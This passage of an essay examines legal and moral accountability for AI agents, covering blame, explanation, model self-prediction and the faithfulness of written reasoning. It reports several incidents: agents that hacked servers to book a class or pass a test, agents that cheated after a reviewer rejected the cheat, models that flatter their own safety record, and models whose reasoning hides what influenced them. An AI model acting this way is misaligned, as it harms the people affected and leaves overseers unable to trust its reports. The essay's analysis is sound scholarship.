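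Restrepo and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to treat invented citations as foreseeable. In their simplified model of how a chatbot weighs earlier text, the chatbot produces six correct passages and then switches to a false one at a point they can calculate. But they reduce the whole system to a single component and choose for themselves the numbers that represent true and false content. The model illustrates how a good start can give a lawyer false confidence, while the court cases are much stronger evidence that lawyers should expect invented citations.

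The record on AI agents is changing quickly too. When the IMDA group discussed Alice's agent in spring 2026, before the Hugging Face attack in July, its members could reasonably call the hack an abnormal escalation. A company that releases a booking assistant now will find it harder to say that nobody imagined an agent breaking into a server to finish a task. It can still point out that OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test with some safeguards off, but the Australian agent that allegedly broke into booking software to get its user into a fitness class is a closer precedent.

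An incident can warn other companies only if they hear about it, but a company that discloses one gives future claimants evidence against itself, so voluntary disclosure is likely to be incomplete. As Yao notes, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents.

### Why criminal intent is harder to show

General knowledge that agents overstep helps to prove negligence much more than it helps to prove most crimes. Federal hacking law, for example, covers people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. Alice intended to book a class, and Company Y to sell an assistant. Knowing that an agent might do something illegal is not the same as wanting it to hack Z. The law does not recognise the agent as a person who can have a guilty mind.

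Prosecutors may then charge the person closest to the accident. After the fatal Uber crash, they found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Recklessness is easier to prove than intent because it requires only that a person knew of a serious risk and unreasonably took it. Published incidents help a prosecutor prove that knowledge, but they help a claimant in a negligence case more, because the claimant need only show that the defendant *should* have known of the risk. Recklessness generally requires actual awareness, so a manager who never read about the Hugging Face attack might be negligent without being reckless. Knowledge can also be divided among a company's employees. Mukherjee and Chang cite a 1987 American decision that let a jury add together what different employees of a bank knew. That could address part of the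 problem of many hands, although combining employees' knowledge does not show that any of them wanted the crime to happen.

A system's design is sometimes better evidence of intent. Mukherjee and Chang argue that if a developer rewards a model for getting around copyright protections, the reward shows what the developer wanted. A goal such as keeping users engaged regardless of the consequences would point to recklessness or negligence instead. Neither applies to Alice's agent unless Y rewarded it for completing bookings by any means.

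Intent is even harder to find when an AI agent hires people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* discusses RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can pay people to do physical tasks. Suppose a user asks an agent to make money, and it hires a courier to deliver a package that turns out to contain stolen goods. When one person tricks another into committing a crime, the law can treat the first as the criminal and the second as innocent. Here software did the tricking, and the user and the courier may both have been unaware that the goods were stolen. Helping with a crime is generally an offence only if the helper meant to assist.

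The paper's proposed reforms include punishing people who knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards, and making users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Punishing someone who deliberately disables a safeguard is easy to defend, because that person made a choice. Strict criminal liability is harder to defend for the courier, who may know less about the agent than anyone else involved. A conviction would condemn someone who had done nothing worse than accept a delivery job.

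## Whether people, who are also hard to predict, are a fair comparison

Couriers, like AI models, are hard to predict. A courier might open a package, sell its contents or leave it out in the rain, and the firm that hired him could not say beforehand whether he would do any of these. Couriers are still held accountable for what they do. If people can be held accountable even though they are opaque and often surprising, unpredictability alone cannot be what prevents accountability for AI.

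There is plenty of evidence that people are opaque, even to themselves. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, cite experiments in which hunger, tiredness and cues that participants did not consciously notice influenced their choices. In one, unnoticed glimpses of a national flag led participants to vote for more centrist parties. Psychologists dispute how well such results hold up when repeated, but when people explain their decisions afterwards, they also seem to leave out much of what caused them. Vallor and Vierkant therefore call knowledge and control "a red herring" in the debate about AI, because if gaps in either removed responsibility, human responsibility would make no sense.

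The comparison with people is a good reply to anyone who thinks that unpredictability alone rules out accountability. It does not show that the methods people use to hold one another accountable will also work on machines. That depends on why those methods work on people.

### Predicting conduct and demanding it

A teacher can expect half her class to hand in their essays late and still expect every student to hand them in on time, because the first expectation is a prediction and the second is a demand. If 60% of the essays arrive late, she should change her prediction, but she has no reason to drop the demand.

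The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann based his account of norms on this difference. People revise a cognitive expectation when events disappoint it, but they hold on to a normative one. In his theory, law consists of normative expectations, and *Legal Function from the Perspective of Luhmann's Social System Theory* describes its attitude as "not learning". A shopkeeper whose window is broken every Saturday may fit shutters, but she does not conclude that people are entitled to break it. Courts make it easier for her to keep demanding that people leave it alone, because they go on declaring the act illegal however often it happens.

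P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" describes what such demands involve in ordinary life. People want a certain amount of goodwill from one another, and they feel resentment when it is missing. A man who treads on someone's hand while trying to help may cause as much pain as one who does not care, but only the second man's indifference is a reason to resent him. R. Jay Wallace built on this in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), where holding a person to a demand means being prone to resentment, indignation or guilt if the person breaks it, or believing that such feelings would be appropriate. Predictability is not part of this definition. Wallace does require that the person be able to grasp moral reasons and act on them, but someone can have that ability and use it erratically.

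Strawson also described an alternative, the objective attitude, for people whom it would be wrong to hold to ordinary demands. An Open University course on his essay gives the examples of a child and an addict, whom we excuse because of who they are or the condition they are in. We may manage, treat or train them, and feel little or no resentment towards them.

This seems the natural attitude to take towards an AI agent, and we can take it while still holding a company to its obligations. A passenger who learns that an airline's chatbot gets one fare question in 100 wrong should check its answers, because her prediction has changed. She can still demand that the airline give correct information about its own fares. The chatbot's unpredictability is no reason to drop that demand, though it may affect how much blame the airline deserves. It is harder to decide whether she could sensibly make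 the same demand of the chatbot.

### What people rely on when they blame one another

Blame depends on norms that both sides know. Vallor and Vierkant draw on the philosopher Victoria McGeer, who argues that people learn shared norms, and keep adjusting them, by noticing how others respond to what they do. Current language models can often state the relevant norm. The agent that hacked a server to book a class wrote that it would normally have asked its user first, and MJ Rathbun's blog post made a moral complaint by accusing Scott Shambaugh of prejudice. Vallor and Vierkant hold that today's systems do not understand norms at all, and that any moral quality in their behaviour comes from the people who design, use and regulate them. A forum can check whether a system follows the norms it states without settling whether it understands them, and the booking agent failed to follow the norm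 it stated. Some of the norms are also unsettled, such as when an agent's promise binds its user.

Blame also works only if whoever receives it lasts long enough to be affected. A courier who hears a complaint on Monday is the same person who delivers parcels on Friday. With an AI agent, the complaint might concern the conversation, the memory file, the weights or the product. The conversation ends, the same weights are running in thousands of other conversations, and the product keeps its name when the developer replaces the weights. Even changing a setting can change how a model behaves. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 answered a question about one kind of harmful behaviour with its reasoning mode on but refused it with the mode off.

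Memory may not be essential to accountability. A driver who cannot remember a crash because of a concussion still has to answer for it, and others can tell her what she did. A company keeps its legal identity even when its whole staff changes. Registers and interaction logs could give an AI agent a similar identity. But the driver can use what she learns about the crash when she next drives, while an agent can do so only if somebody gives it the record or trains it on what happened.

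Blame is supposed to change people. Vallor and Vierkant follow McGeer and Manuel Vargas in treating responsible agency as a skill that needs constant practice rather than a fixed trait. On this view, people blame one another partly to become better at noticing what matters morally. The victim's indignation may still move a person who could not have foreseen a harm to prevent it from happening again. This is one of the better answers to Matthias, because it gives people a reason to demand a response even from someone who lacked control at the time.

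The answer extends less clearly to machines. A user's reproach can change a model's next reply, but the effect usually ends with the conversation. In Vaid's experiments, about a third of the agents that saw a reviewer reject a cheat then cheated anyway. The philosopher Gogoshin argues that a machine could be responsible simply by reliably acting according to moral norms, and that engineers have ways to make it do so. Vallor and Vierkant reply that responsibility requires influence on an agent's own moral judgement, and that nobody calls an asteroid responsible just because people can steer it away from Earth. The asteroid is a poor comparison for a system that responds to written reasons. But the developer decides whether a reproach changes the model's weights, so a victim who wants lasting change has to persuade the developer.

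Finally, people need enough in common to judge one another's excuses. Everyone on a disciplinary panel has been tired, and knows that tiredness can explain an unanswered email but not a forged signature. The panel has no such experience of being an agent. If an agent says it hacked a server because the class might have filled up, the panel can't tell from experience whether that sort of worry usually leads agents to hack servers or whether something else caused it.

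A developer can test an AI agent's excuse in a way that no court could test a human defendant's. It can rerun the same weights with one detail changed, such as whether the server works or the user is awake, and count how often the agent hacks the server. If the agent still does so when it could have asked the user, the excuse fails. These results may be better evidence than a panel's intuition about tiredness, but somebody has to repeat the tests when the model changes, and outsiders need the developer's cooperation.

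### The missing vulnerability

Vallor and Vierkant think the most important thing AI lacks is mutual vulnerability. A person who harms another risks the victim's anger, other people's disapproval and her own shame. The victim has duties too, such as listening to that person's answer and treating her with some respect. Because each can hurt the other, both have reason to be careful with their power.

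They compare two wrong diagnoses that each leave a patient permanently disabled. In one, a doctor misses the disease and cannot say why, even in hindsight. The patient still knows who has to answer for it, and the doctor's reputation, confidence and income are all at risk. Seeing the patient's distress may also lead the doctor to check similar cases with a colleague in future. In the other, the patient uploads test results to an AI system, which gives the wrong diagnosis. A medical professional checks samples of the system's diagnoses, but she never meets the patients and works in a team with engineers and data scientists. It is not obvious why she should answer to this patient when the person who built the model does not.

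Vallor and Vierkant then suppose that the same professional invented the system, built it and was the only person to deploy it. She understands its mistake no better than before, yet it now seems clear that she has to answer for it. They conclude that the gap came from the problem of many hands, not from the lack of knowledge and control.

The comparison is convincing about opacity, because the system is equally opaque to an inventor working alone and to one working in a team. It is less convincing about control. An inventor who runs the whole system can withdraw it, retrain it or add a check, but a team member may be unable to do any of this alone. Vallor and Vierkant's other main example suggests that control matters a great deal. An airline desk agent faces stranded passengers who are justifiably angry, but automation has left her with almost nothing to do except read out what is on the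 screen. She is vulnerable to their anger but has no power to change anything, and Vallor and Vierkant accept that her vulnerability no longer builds trust or makes anyone more responsible.

MJ Rathbun's operator was in the opposite position. They had full power over the agent but little to fear from its victim, Shambaugh, because he did not know who they were. Accountability failed in both cases. A victim needs to reach someone who can change the system and has something to lose if they respond badly. An organisation can create such a position, for example by appointing a doctor who can suspend the diagnostic software and must meet any patient it harms.

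Vallor and Vierkant would probably want more than this, since they value the exchange between two people for its own sake, not only for its effects. They admit that large companies had the same problem long before AI, and they leave a full solution to later work. They expect AI to make the problem worse because it usually takes over parts of a job and leaves a person, like the desk agent, in charge of the rest. Each such change can leave that person able to answer for a little less.

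### Three meanings of "explain"

A patient who asks a doctor to explain a mistake wants to know the doctor's reasons. When the mistake involves an AI system, "explain" can mean three different things, and much of the disagreement about whether to require explanations from AI systems comes from confusing them.

| What someone might explain | In the Air Canada case | What a forum can do with it |
|---|---|---|
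| What caused the output | How the chatbot came to give Jake Moffatt the wrong refund policy | Work out how to prevent a repeat, or whether a precaution would have helped |
| The system's stated reason | What the chatbot would have written if Moffatt had asked it why | Treat it as a lead to check |
| The company's justification | Why the airline thought the chatbot was ready to advise passengers | Judge whether the airline took reasonable care |

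The tribunal ruled against Air Canada on the company's justification alone, without knowing the cause. Oimann and Tollon similarly argue that engineers could not solve the problem of responsibility by making AI systems transparent and tracing every cause and effect. Someone would still have to decide what those facts mean for the people involved.

Sometimes the justification depends on the cause. An airline might say it had installed a filter that should have caught the mistake, and the tribunal would then want to know why the filter failed. But the tribunal might learn more from a test showing that the filter misses 30% of wrong answers than from a diagram of the model's weights.

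### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. In 2018 a British House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to use AI for decisions that substantially affect someone's life unless the AI could give a "full and satisfactory explanation". Human judges do not meet this standard if it includes explaining how their minds work. A judge can list the factors behind a sentence, but nobody can see how her brain weighed them, and her own account of this may be wrong. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was telling the truth, though that view may rest on little more than an impression.

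Zerilli and colleagues think people need explanations that give reasons, such as that Mary stayed in on Saturday because she is saving for a house. A list of the firing patterns in Mary's brain would be more detailed but much less useful. They think AI systems can provide something equivalent to reasons. For example, an insurer's software could show a driver that she would have paid the lowest price if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

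People seem to apply a double standard. Judges, recruiters and doctors do not have to explain every decision, and Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues think people tolerate this because they wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide, according to Young (2022).

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that human minds are opaque but denies that this makes people comparable to AI. The hidden processes in people developed slowly and are fairly similar from one person to the next, so others know from long experience roughly what those processes lead to. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals. A prejudiced recruiter will probably discriminate in familiar ways, while software might discriminate in a new way that nobody knows to look for. Hill adds that it would also be unwise to entrust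 decisions to humans who varied as much and changed as fast as AI does, so the same standard applies to both, and current AI is further from meeting it.

This is a strong reply, but it supports closer scrutiny in general rather than explanation in particular. To check whether recruiting software discriminates in an unfamiliar way, for example, an auditor could submit thousands of paired applications that differ in one detail and compare the results. Hill also overlooks that many copies of an AI model run on identical weights. AI is more uniform than people in this respect, which makes testing more informative.

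Other critics point out that engineers can inspect and redesign software in ways that nobody can redesign a brain. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after its automatic control system had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The system relied on a single sensor, which was faulty. That explanation is useful because a regulator can require a second sensor. An explanation in terms of reasons, such as that the system "believed" the nose was too high, is nearly useless. People cannot give the deeper kind of explanation about themselves, but that is a poor reason not to ask for one about software when it is available and would save lives.

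Zerilli and colleagues also consider the objection that machines need more scrutiny because nobody can punish them. They answer that punishment exists to counteract bad motives, which machines do not have. This answer was more plausible in 2019 than it is now. Developers train agents by rewarding high scores, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. Whether or not that counts as a motive, it led to behaviour that people use penalties to discourage.

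Zerilli and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides. For parole decisions or medical screening, they would require regular performance checks in either case. The company would still have much to account for under this standard. A hospital that hires a surgeon examines her qualifications, watches her early operations and records how her patients fare. It does not have to explain how her brain works, but if it had skipped all those steps, pointing out that surgeons are opaque too would be a weak defence.

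### Models' accounts of themselves

A hospital can also ask the surgeon which operations she finds difficult. She may overestimate her skill, but her answer will still reflect her own strengths and weaknesses. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a language model's predictions about itself similarly reflect that particular model. They ran nine models, three of them both with and without a reasoning mode, through nine evaluations covering matters such as tool misuse, discrimination and lying under pressure. They then asked each model to predict its own behaviour in different situations.

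One of the evaluations measured how often a model abandoned a correct exam answer when the user disagreed. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never do this in any subject, but it did, and more often in some subjects than in others. The average behaviour of other models was a better guide to these differences than Llama's own predictions, even when Llama had seen the exact questions.

The results were similar overall. The table shows how well each kind of answer predicted where a behaviour was more common.

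| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its answers about itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answers about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answers about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about *themselves*, given the same questions | 0.35 |

A model's description of itself therefore mostly described AI assistants in general, even though the models had individual differences to report. They were very similar in which exam subjects they found hard, but differed a great deal in when they broke a company's policies as agents. The larger and newer models, including GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing their own particular behavior.

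The one reliable effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. Models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general. People flatter themselves too, and Blandfort and Pawar did not test any, so their study cannot show that people know themselves better. But a forum that questions a person at least learns something about that person, whereas one model's "I would never do that" could just as well have come from another model.

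Records were more useful. When a model was given its own results from other parts of an evaluation, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.19. When Claude Sonnet 4 was given the same results as an outside analyst, its predictions correlated at 0.28. This suggests an investigator should have someone else analyse an agent's record before asking the agent to interpret it.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried training four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the kinds of behaviour the records covered, but not other kinds. The training also changed how each model behaved, so its predictions partly described its behaviour before the training. A developer that wants an agent to describe itself accurately may therefore do better to let it look up its records than to train it to remember them.

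### Whether written reasoning reveals the cause

These were predictions, whereas a forum usually asks about something that has already happened. The forum may then have access to the reasoning that many models write before they answer or act. This reasoning is also text that the model generated, and it may omit what determined the decision, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it.

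Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reports what influenced its answer by planting a hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Much newer models have replaced both, so these exact figures may no longer apply, but the method shows why people should check written reasoning before relying on it.

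A simple calculation shows how little reassurance clean reasoning can give. Suppose that a clue determines half of a model's answers, and that the reasoning mentions it in 25% of those cases and never in the others. Among answers whose reasoning does *not* mention the clue, the share that it nevertheless determined is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5} \approx 43\%.$$

An investigator who reads the reasoning and finds nothing suspicious should lower the probability only from 50% to 43%. Reasoning that mentions something suspicious is much more informative. When one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that its task was impossible and its peers were joining in, investigators had good reason to look at how the agents influenced one another. A forum can therefore treat written reasoning rather like a suspect's statement, where an admission usually counts for more than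 a denial.

Vallor and Vierkant stress that the reasons people give can be just as incomplete. A forum can compare a human witness's story with other witnesses' accounts and with what people in that position generally do. With a model, somebody can instead remove the clue and run the question again, which tests the stated reason more directly than cross-examination could.

### How an explanation can shift blame

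Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that when software explains its decisions afterwards, even an accurate explanation can direct attention to the wrong party. People blame one another partly for their reasons for acting, so software that gives reasons may look like a proper target for blame, and the company that designed it may escape notice.

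Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. This shows that people are willing to blame machines, but the claim that explanations make them more willing is a prediction. If it is correct, a company could benefit from giving its software a confident first-person voice.

Blame can also shift to the person whom the decision affects. Explanations that tell people what they could have done differently are meant to give them more control. The driver in the earlier example learns that she would have paid less for insurance if she had driven less at night, which suggests that the price is up to her. It isn't if she is a nurse who works night shifts, and the explanation also leaves out that somebody at the insurer chose to count night driving and set the limit at 10%. Lima and colleagues give the similar example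 of an applicant who learns that the bank refused her a loan because she had too little collateral, but can do nothing about it. They also fear that in American employment law, where workers have to prove discrimination, an apparently helpful explanation could leave a rejected applicant responsible for proving a case about software she neither controls nor understands.

The people who operate a system also risk being blamed for its mistakes, because they are closest to them. Lima and colleagues mention this only briefly, but it may be the most common problem with AI agents. Shortwave's founder said that agents like Heyneman's can run into trouble when the prompt contains conflicting instructions, an explanation that points towards the user. An agent that explains each step and asks for approval before taking it can also shift blame to the user. The company can later show that the user read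 the explanation and clicked "approve", even if the explanation left out the risk that mattered.

Lima and colleagues recommend that developers prefer models that people can understand from the start, avoid wording that presents the software as the decision-maker, and test explanations on the people who will receive them. They do not call for less explanation. A company could also explain its own part in the decision. For example, the insurer's letter to the nurse could state who decided to charge more for night driving, what evidence they had, and how she can challenge the decision.
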